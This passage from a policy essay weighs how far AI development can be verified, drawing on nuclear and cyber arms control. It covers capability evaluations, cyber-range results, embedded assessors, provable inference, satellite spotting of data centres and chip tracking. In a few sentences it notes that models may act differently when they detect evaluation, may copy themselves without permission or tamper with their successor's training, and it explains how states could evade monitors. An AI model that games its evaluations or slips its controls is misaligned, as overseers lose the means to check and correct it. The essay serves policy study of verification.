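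Mandiant thought a Rostelecom subsidiary or an associate might have written the malware for an exercise, such as one held with the Russian energy ministry in 2021, but the evidence was not conclusive. TechRadar's *This dangerous Russian-linked malware could shut down power grids* reports that Mandiant also considered it possible that someone else had reused code from the cyber range, with or without permission.

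*COSMICENERGY* (Wylie, 2023), an analysis for Dragos, argues that the program was probably for training or for testing defences. The program's first part is supposed to break into a server and deliver the second, which sends commands to the grid, but errors in it prevent the delivery. The second part runs, but it can only address equipment with numbers that the developers wrote into the code. About 98 per cent of its functions match a freely available software library. Fixed numbers could also suit a weapon meant for one substation, but the errors make this less likely, as does the original file name, which seems to refer to an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques.

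Analysts had the complete CosmicEnergy program, could read its code and found a clue to the cyber range it came from. They still could not establish who wrote it, or whether it was a weapon, a teaching aid or a test for defenders. Such finds are also rare. WaterISAC's *OT/ICS Threat Awareness* counts CosmicEnergy as perhaps the eighth known piece of malware aimed at industrial control systems.

### Better replicas

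The need for live trials may also be shrinking. On a platform like Expedition Cloud, operators can already attack a copy of a particular foreign network as often as they like. AI could make this practice much more productive, because a system that writes and runs code can try many variants overnight and would quickly find the kind of errors that stopped CosmicEnergy from working.

Automation can't correct a replica that is wrong. If the copy leaves out a relay that the real substation has, every variant of the attack will fail to allow for it. The attackers then need better information about the target, and although AI can help them interpret stolen plans, somebody still has to steal them. This matters less for office networks, which consist largely of standard software that anyone can buy, so a range with enough automation might make live trials against them unnecessary. Attacks on power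 stations and factories will probably depend on knowledge of the real site for longer. Getting that knowledge may leave traces in the victim's network, but they would be traces of spying, which states do all the time for other reasons.

### Could monitoring be built piece by piece?

John Maurer, a historian who defended cyber arms control in The National Interest, would say this is too pessimistic. Nuclear monitoring once looked just as hopeless. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control uranium from the mine onwards, because there seemed to be no other way to catch cheating. The Soviet Union refused. Three years later, American aircraft carrying radiation sensors detected the first Soviet test. By 1958, scientists from both countries had worked out that inspectors could use sensors to decide where to look, instead of searching a whole country.

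Verification by satellite required political groundwork as well as engineering. The United States promoted the idea that national airspace ends about 60 miles up, and it deliberately did not formally protest when Sputnik passed overhead in 1957. The two superpowers did not accept reconnaissance satellites as a legal means of verification until a 1972 treaty. Maurer concludes that the ability to control nuclear weapons does not come from their technical characteristics.

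Maurer is right that people had to invent the organisations and the law. But aircraft detected the Soviet test in 1949 because the bomb had thrown radioactive material into the air. The monitoring points that Rowe and colleagues propose could also become much better over time at finding trials on live networks, but they would not detect a test on a closed range, because its traffic never passes through them. Maurer acknowledges that the key characteristics of cyber technology are "obviously very different".

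His history offers a more useful lesson about what to ban. The treaty of 1963 prohibited the tests that governments could monitor and did not cover the rest. ICT4Peace's *How Can Arms Control and Disarmament Contribute to a Secure Cyberspace* (2022) recommends the same gradual approach but concedes that solutions from arms control cannot simply be transferred. Helene Pleil, a researcher in Berlin, reviewed the literature and interviewed experts with her colleagues. The experts saw no chance of verifying limits on cyber weapons, mainly because inspections would be too intrusive, so she argues in Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach?* that governments should ban certain actions instead.

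Outsiders can at least notice an attack on a power grid. *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) points out that if a cyber weapon is defined by its target and purpose, nobody can apply the definition until someone has used the program. That definition can therefore support a ban on attacks but not a ban on testing, which happens before the program is used.

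### What it means to find nothing

The traces that outsiders find are useful mainly for accusing someone. FireEye's evidence linked an institute to an attack that had already happened, and it would have helped a government decide how to respond. A test ban also needs to reassure governments when there is no sign of a violation, which depends on how likely a test is to leave a trace that monitors will find.

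Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that a state has carried out a forbidden test, and d the chance that monitors would detect such a test. If they find nothing, the probability falls to

p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

Suppose the probability of a violation, p, is 50 per cent before monitors look for tests. If they would detect 95 per cent of tests, as a good seismic network might for explosions well above its detection threshold, finding nothing reduces that probability to about 5 per cent. If they would detect 5 per cent of cyber tests, finding nothing reduces it only to about 49 per cent.

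The one-in-twenty figure is only an illustration, and a real one would be very hard to get. Seismologists can check their network against explosions of known time and size, but outsiders know only of the cyber weapon tests that left a trace or that somebody talked about, and they can't count the rest.

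## Which stage of AI development corresponds to a weapons test

The counterpart of a nuclear test in AI development is the capability evaluation, because both try out something that has already been built. The argument for verifiable limits on AI instead treats a large training run as the counterpart, but a training run makes the model. Its closest equivalent in a nuclear programme is the production of enriched uranium or plutonium. Both require large facilities and a lot of electricity, and neither shows how well the finished product will work.

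The comparison with uranium is imperfect because developers can copy a trained model at almost no cost. A limit on uranium production also limits the number of bombs, but once a monitor misses the first forbidden training run, stopping later runs does little to limit the number of copies. A training run is also partly a test, because only a full-size run shows whether a new training method works at that scale. A limit on large runs would therefore restrict what developers can learn as well as what they can make. Unlike a nuclear test, which destroys the device, a training run also leaves developers with the model itself.

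Governments have always verified limits on production differently from test bans. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit a state's declared plants, measure the material and install cameras and seals, all with the state's cooperation. Finding undeclared plants is largely a job for intelligence agencies, and their record is mixed. They missed most of Iraq's enrichment programme before the 1991 Gulf War, but they found the plant Iran was building inside a mountain at Fordow before it began operating. If training is a kind of production, this experience is a better guide to what monitors can expect than the seismologists' record.

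### The stages of development

Developers first train many small models to compare methods and predict how a large one will perform. In the main training run, the large model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, write software and use tools, often by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding successful attempts. Developers evaluate the model, usually at several points during development, and then release it or use it internally.

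The table applies the four conditions to each stage.

| Stage | Necessity | External signature | Distinguishability | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | high | very weak | very poor | early, but too vague to act on |
| Main training run | high, unless the developer can copy or build on another model | strong if the run is large | partial, since the same chips can serve users | good if observers notice the site or the run before it ends |
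| Further training | high for many skills | weaker | poor, since much of it looks like ordinary use | late |
| Capability evaluation | moderate | almost none | very poor | depends on the developer |
| Release | low, since a company can use a model internally | clear | good | too late, since the model already exists |

The main training run comes closest to meeting all four conditions, but observers who detected one and estimated its size would still not know how capable the model will become. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the strongest models, saw this when it tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the American company Anthropic. The newer version, which had the same name, solved an attack exercise called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed the exercise before. AISI noted that later versions of a model can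 change AISI's estimate of what the best AI can do, even when no new model has come out.

An evaluation is only moderately necessary. A developer who skips it will know less about what the model can do, but can still use the model and see what happens. If an attempt fails, the developer can try again with the same model.

A ban on evaluations would also be undesirable, because it would leave the model in existence while depriving its developer and everyone else of evidence that it was dangerous. Any agreement would probably require evaluations instead, so monitors would be looking for skipped or faked tests.

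### How little computing an evaluation needs

To generate one token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, a model performs roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) for each parameter it uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time therefore needs about 2×10¹¹ FLOP per token.

A thorough test of hacking skill might take a billion tokens. On an exercise called The Last Ones, for example, AISI typically gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. The total is then:

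10⁹ tokens × 2×10¹¹ FLOP per token = 2×10²⁰ FLOP

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 100 of these chips perform 4×10¹⁶ FLOP per second. They would finish the evaluation in 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes.

In practice it would take longer, because a model writes its answer one token at a time and the chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. At 5 per cent utilisation, the same work takes about 11 hours. A model attacking a network also has to wait for the network to respond.

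A very large training run might use 5×10²⁶ FLOP, 2.5 million times as much as the evaluation. The same 100 chips would need about 400 years to complete it at 40 per cent utilisation. A developer with 100,000 H100s could finish in about five months, but the chips would draw around 100 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites may start to miss facilities that draw less than about 10 megawatts, and the 100 chips for the evaluation draw only about 0.1 megawatts.

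These figures are rough, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their precision. A thousand evaluations of this size would use only 0.04 per cent as much computation as the training run. The developer could run the evaluation on a small part of the data centre used to train the model, or in any rented one, without drawing an unusual amount of power.

### Hacking evaluations take place on cyber ranges

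To test whether a model can break into a company, evaluators let it attack a simulated company on the same kind of closed network that states use to try out cyber weapons. One such simulation, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four connected networks. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

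AISI then built harder ranges, the hardest of which is Zero Energy. AISI worked on it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this network has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The table gives results for three OpenAI models, with times and costs from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

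| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median price, all 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000. The range took five months to design, build and secure, so preparing the test took far more effort than running it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

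The models worked out and tested ideas about the network and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its ranges before. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the model for hacking. The results are strong evidence that these models can break into a fairly well-defended network without human help, but weaker evidence that they could do so while skilled defenders were trying to stop them.

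This evaluation was no easier for an outside observer to detect than a cyber weapon test. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and the public learned of the results on 1 December because AISI published them. A government that wanted to use the same model for attacks could run the same test for about the same price and keep the results secret. Even a recording of the whole session would not show whether it was an evaluation like AISI's or preparation for an attack.

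Tests of other dangerous abilities would be at least as hard to detect. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, an evaluator may only need to ask it questions and have experts grade the answers.

### What companies choose to show

Outsiders currently know a good deal about AI evaluations because companies publish them. A system card is a document a developer issues with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, reports that the model resists attempts to get around its safeguards much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

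Companies also let outsiders do some of the testing. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given independent groups early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, the outside tests covered hacking, laboratory work and whether the model would deceive the people overseeing it.

In the autumn of 2026 companies began to invite evaluators into their offices. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic wants its evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and says they should not own shares in the company.

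Anthropic can still remove confidential details from a report, and it has done so extensively. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

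New START had a better solution to the conflict between secrecy and monitoring. The treaty limited the number of warheads, and the covers on them hid their design but not their number. To monitor a limit on training runs, inspectors would need the details of computing and training that Anthropic calls commercially sensitive.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR and three other organisations that study AI systems: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. The assessors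 publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to do anything.

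These arrangements are of limited use for arms control because they are voluntary. The company chooses the assessors, agrees the terms with them, and could decline to renew. That may be good enough for a public that wants to know how a company manages its risks, but a rival government would want to send its own people. It would question whether to believe assessors who work inside the other side's most important laboratory.

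### Models that stay inside the company

Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, so the public may learn nothing about a model that a company keeps for its own use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, long before release, for instance if a model started running copies of itself without permission or tampered with the training of its successor. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release.

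Some assessors do see internal models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable model at the time, including the model's written reasoning. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release anything. The companies then approved which private information METR could disclose. The GPT-6 Astra system card mentions an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model does what its developers intend and can block the model from internal use.

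METR's exercise is useful evidence about the companies that took part. But it depended on each company handing over its strongest model, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether there is a better one. Assessors who work in the building and talk to the staff have a better chance of hearing about it. A government laboratory that was secretly breaking an agreement would not let them in, so a lack of worrying reports from it would be no more reassuring than a lack of evidence of cyber tests.

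### Checking that the right model was tested

A developer that agrees to an evaluation could still cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it uses. Checking the model's name would not rule this out, since different versions can share a name, as the two versions of Mythos Preview did. AISI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and without its safeguards, so the system it tested was slightly different from the one intended for the public.

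*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved and hide each side's data from the other. The inspector would check that the parameters and code in the protected area during the evaluation were the same as those used afterwards. Nvidia's chips already offer a version of these protected areas. But the report warns that existing chips may not withstand a determined government, which could have the machine in its own building for months and try to break into it.

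Cryptographic methods rely less on the hardware. In November 2026 Anthropic and its academic partners published FlashProve, a prototype for "provable inference". The provider first issues a commitment, a short piece of data that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. It can then supply a proof with each response that the committed model produced that response. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify rules on the pace of AI development.

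Proofs of this kind used to be impractically slow for large models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described the best ones as thousands of times slower than running the model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve needs, on average, about 72 times as much computing as running the model, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load its developers tried. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second for a model that uses 17 billion parameters at a time.

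At that speed, 100 H100s could prove a billion-token evaluation in about 25 hours. The larger model in the estimate above would take about six days if the work grows in proportion to the number of parameters in use. That is affordable for an evaluation, but hardly any company would accept 72 times the computing costs for all of its customers' use.

The inspector can check a random sample of responses instead of every one. Suppose a company secretly uses a different model for 1 per cent of its responses. If the inspector demands proofs for 500 responses chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. Checking a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds, so one machine could check all 500 in less than two and a half hours. The company must not know in advance which responses the inspector will pick.

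*TOPLOC*, a method that needs less computation, records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. In its developers' experiments, it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. But checking the fingerprint requires repeating the calculations with a copy of the model. No government would give a rival its best model for this, so TOPLOC suits models that are already public.

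Companies have their own reasons to develop such tools. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that the tools could reveal tampering by insiders, and that an auditor could use proof of which version is running to check whether an earlier evaluation is still valid. FlashProve needs more work before governments could rely on it. Its developers have proved the protocol sound in the proof-checking language Lean, but they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running program match in every detail.

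An authentic evaluation can still be misleading. According to MIRI's *Summary*, AI is still improving faster than evaluators' ability to test it. MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, has an interest in this conclusion, but the quick defeat of Zero Energy supports it. A model may also recognise that it is being evaluated and behave differently, as Apollo Research and OpenAI have found in joint work.

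None of these methods can prove that a developer has no other model. A company could submit a weaker model for evaluation, show truthfully that all its customers use that model, and keep a stronger one for itself. To rule this out, inspectors would have to account for the chips that could have trained the stronger model or could be running it.

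## What outsiders can see of a large AI training run

To account for the chips that could train a secret model, a monitor first has to find the buildings that house them. The monitor then has to work out whether those chips are training a model and, if so, whether the agreement allows that training run.

In the nuclear case, monitors can come close to answering all of these questions from a single seismic signal. It shows where the explosion took place, so they don't have to find the test site beforehand, and any nuclear explosion breaks the treaty. A training run sends out no signal of its own. Outsiders can detect the data centre, but it looks much the same whether its chips are used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

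### The signs of a data centre

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and the heat has to leave the building. Cooling equipment is therefore the most useful sign of an AI data centre. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, keeps a public database of these sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories:

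- cooling units with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building
- a row of backup generators, usually diesel
- an electrical substation nearby

The search for a data centre usually begins with a tip. After The New York Times mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts looked through satellite images of Madison County and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. The analysts have also found Amazon and Microsoft data centres by accident, while looking for part of a Meta data centre in Ohio.

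Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its power from the cooling equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power used by the computers and network equipment, and the overhead allows for other sources of heat, such as lighting. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI used these figures to calculate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which works out at about 212 megawatts.

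Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Seismologists are less accurate for an explosion at an unfamiliar site, where choosing the wrong formula can change the estimated yield threefold. But the power estimates depend on identifying the cooling equipment correctly. Analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for the building. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, although one can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

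Outsiders can also use satellite images to check what companies say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its developer's announcements. On 21 April 2025 the developer reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August.

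In Memphis, outsiders used aerial photographs to enforce a limit. The AI company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre, but photographs taken from a chartered aircraft in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Arms control monitors do similar work on a larger scale, but turbines are easier to count because they stand outdoors. A foreign government would have needed permission to fly the aircraft over Memphis, but it could have bought the satellite image.

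### How small a site can observers find?

The estimate that satellites may start to miss facilities below 10 megawatts comes from a single experiment. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built an image classifier to recognise data centres in pictures taken from above. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every facility in its sample with a capacity above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

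The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real detection threshold could be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They don't say how many large facilities the sample included, and a perfect score is weaker evidence if there were few. If there were 20, a classifier that misses 14 per cent of large facilities would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding them all.

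They also don't report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres. If it misidentified one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of 200,000 buildings would produce 200 false leads. Searching a country is also harder than sorting a set of pictures. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centres from images alone if they don't already know where to look. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic, but they too would use satellites only as a first filter and check the results by other means.

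There is a good physical reason to expect small sites to be harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the cooling equipment that sites of different sizes need:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
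| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | packaged air-conditioning units | ordinary commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks unusual. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre shipping container, and its air conditioning looks like that of many shops and offices.

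Electricity records could help outsiders find a data centre, because it uses a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less when people go home. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. The records also belong to the other country's utilities, and a state hiding a data centre could generate its own power. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise from cooling machinery have to be close to the building, so they can confirm a suspected site but can't be used to search a whole country.

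This assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A state could build underground or inside what looks like another kind of plant. It might even build under water, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that few companies have experience of this, and the state would have to trust one of them to keep quiet.

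### Following the chips

Monitors can also start with the factories that make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. In a 2023 paper that much later work builds on, Yonadav Shavit was among the first to propose tracking every large AI chip from the factory onwards. No such system covers the chips already in use, so researchers use company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage to estimate where those chips went.

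Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide, of which 15.7 million have an identified owner. Another 1.12 million belong to unspecified Chinese owners and 3.36 million to other customers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is not very reassuring, because a cluster of that size would be about as large as the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI.

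Even that limit depends on the ownership data being right. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese figures, so a chip that has gone to a secret site may still be counted as its first buyer's. The data also do not show who uses the chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. But Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so a monitor with access to their records would have covered most of it.

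Knowing the owner is not the same as knowing the location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had linked only 15 per cent of the world's capacity to particular sites, but that figure is out of date. It goes back to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 American sites in November 2025, when the world total was about 15 million H100-equivalents. The coverage has since tripled:

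| Date | Share of world AI computing capacity at sites in the database |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 15 per cent |
| 31 March 2026 | 26 per cent |
| 16 September 2026 | 44 per cent |
| 3 December 2026 | 46 per cent |

The latest figure has a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports 86 sites in September.

Epoch AI mostly looks for large sites that opened in 2024 or later and has not tried to list every smaller one, so much of the missing capacity is at sites it has not searched for. Most of the sites it has found were never secret, since their owners announced them or applied for permits. The 46 per cent figure therefore does not measure the chance of finding a hidden data centre, but the increase does show how much a small research group can find in a year with commercial images and public documents. Most of the sites are in the United States,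 where local governments often publish permits online. In a country that publishes less, analysts have to rely more on images.

### Why a satellite cannot see the training

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how much an analyst can learn from images. The site, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, has several large buildings, and analysts have followed each of them since workers began to clear the land in October 2023. They concluded that the first building was running in June 2025 because some of its cooling-tower fans left coloured streaks in the image, which means they were turning. In March 2026 there was water vapour above the same building, while a second building had new cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it. By May the second building's fans were turning too, and cars were parked outside. A third building was running by August. Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity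 at about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

Turning fans show that something inside a data centre is producing heat, but training a model and running one both produce heat, often on the same chips. Outsiders learned the purpose of two other projects in Inner Mongolia from what people said, and the buildings would look the same if that purpose changed. The Chinese company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at one data centre and use them to serve its users, not for training, according to TechNode (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The operator of the other says it handles requests related to training, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*.

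Better cameras will probably not solve this. The satellite company SatVu launched a thermal camera in March 2026 that can distinguish details 3.5 metres across. It may be able to show which halls are hot, and therefore whether a site declared idle is really idle, but it could not show what the chips are calculating.

The most distinctive feature of a training run is the traffic between its chips. Thousands of chips work on the same model and repeatedly combine their results. This traffic stays on the data centre's internal network. Far less data enters or leaves the building, and a careful operator can disconnect the training network from the internet.

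Someone with a power meter inside the data centre could learn more, but the operator has to allow it. Chips used for training tend to work in step, while the load from customers rises and falls with demand. Baker and colleagues think such measurements may be enough to tell development from everyday use, but not to check a rule that bans only certain kinds of training. The later stages of training would be harder to recognise because they look much like ordinary use.

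### Six ways to check what the chips are doing

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, assume that a state has agreed to cooperate but may cheat. The state declares its large data centres and what it uses them for. Inspectors then have to check that the declared work took place, that it followed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no undeclared data centres. A state that cheats will choose the check that is easiest to get around, so the whole system is about as good as that check.

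They describe six largely independent ways of checking, which they call layers. The last column gives their assessment of July 2025.

| Layer | How it works | How ready it was |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | the chips keep signed records of what they ran | limited versions existed, but attackers could probably break them |
| Network taps | separate devices record samples of the data passing between chips | the strongest versions required redesigned hardware |
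| Power meters and other sensors | inspectors compare the chips' activity with the declared work and re-run parts of it | the method still had unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | employees report violations in confidence | usable at short notice |
| Interviews | inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | usable at short notice |
| National intelligence | states use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | already in use |

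Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement rather than one of the six, because a state can hide a building from a satellite and an image does not show what the chips are doing.

Re-running declared work is the most direct way to check a claim about training, and it was a central part of Shavit's 2023 proposal. The developer regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model during training. An inspector picks two consecutive copies at random, starts from the earlier one, and repeats the calculation with the declared data and code. The result should closely match the later copy. Repeating a few short stretches takes far less computation than repeating the whole run. However, researchers have found ways to fake a training history, so the inspector also needs tests that detect fakes, and these tests are not yet complete.

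The inspector also needs a computer that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster with divided control. The inspecting side supplies and operates the chips, so it can trust the result. The inspected side controls the building, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave, so its model cannot leak.

Re-running work can confirm a declared training run, but it can't reveal an undeclared one on the same chips. To detect one, inspectors would compare the power the chips used with the power the declared work should have needed. The comparison will never be exact. A site with 100,000 H100s can perform about 5×10²⁶ FLOP in five months, so if inspectors could not account for 5 per cent of the power, the developer could have hidden a run of up to 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP. Meters on individual chips would reduce the error, but this would require making and installing millions of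 them, because millions of chips are in use.

Chips that record their own activity would avoid this guesswork. The protected areas on Nvidia's chips are a first step, and AISI has used features of this kind in a trial with Anthropic. But such features have a poor record against attackers. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. If a flaw is in the hardware, the only remedy may be to replace the chips. At $30,000 each, replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

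The methods that depend on people need no new technology. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting those at Microsoft who ran the computers. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94 per cent. With 30 people it would be 26 per cent. In practice the chances are not independent, since a government would choose loyal staff and watch them, so both figures are probably too high. The number of people involved may also fall as AI takes over more of the work.

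Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident than Baker and colleagues about data centres that inspectors know of and can enter. They argue that if inspectors cannot tell from any instrument what the chips are doing, they can have the operator switch the chips off, and can then check that they stay off. This would work technically, but switching off chips worth billions of dollars over a doubtful meter reading would be a drastic step, and a government that expected it to happen often would be unlikely to sign.

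Some of the technology has advanced since July 2025, but FlashProve's proofs only show how someone used a model, not how its developer trained it.

### Whether a run is allowed

What monitors need to know about a run depends on the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above a fixed number of FLOP. One sets the ceiling at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. For a high ceiling, an outside estimate of a site's size already says a lot, because no site can train faster than its chips allow:

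shortest time to reach the ceiling = ceiling / (number of chips × FLOP per second that each chip achieves)

A site with 81,000 H100-equivalents, the estimated size of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, would need almost a year to reach 10²⁷ FLOP if each achieved 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 40 per cent of an H100's maximum speed. Using less precise arithmetic could cut that time by about half. A monitor who knows when the buildings started running can therefore say that the site has not yet broken a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, without knowing what it has been doing, as long as the developer isn't combining several sites. With a ceiling of 10²⁵, the same site could break the rule in less than four days, and the monitor would learn almost nothing from its size.

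Two of the proposals also limit processing speed, one of them to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. That is the maximum speed of about 10,000 H100s, close to the size at which satellites seem to start detecting data centres reliably. Like the nuclear test ban, such a limit could apply regardless of purpose. If it covered every data centre, outsiders could spot most violations from the size of the site. But it would outlaw most of today's large data centres, including those that only serve customers, and it is hard to imagine the companies or their governments accepting that.

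Daley considers a milder rule, under which the United States and China would each declare every training run above an agreed size in advance and let the other monitor it. Only undeclared runs would be forbidden, so neither country would have to stop. Each would get a warning of what the other was doing, which Daley thinks both might want if neither expects a small lead to last. A country that believes its lead will be decisive has no reason to give it up by joining.

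Daley defends monitoring training because a large run is "a reasonably visible industrial event". It needs chips, power and many people working together, and it can produce evidence before the model is finished. This is an advantage over nuclear monitoring, which can only establish afterwards that a test took place. A large run lasts weeks or months, so other governments may have time to object before it ends. Building a new data centre gives even earlier notice. Epoch AI estimates that the buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of construction to full operation.

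But the early notice applies only to new buildings. A company that already runs a large data centre for its customers can switch some of the chips to training without any construction or extra cooling equipment. Dozens of sites are now big enough for this. At those sites, "reasonably visible" describes only the building, and other governments will get no warning of a run unless the operator has agreed to meters, taps or inspectors.

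### Better monitoring also reveals secrets

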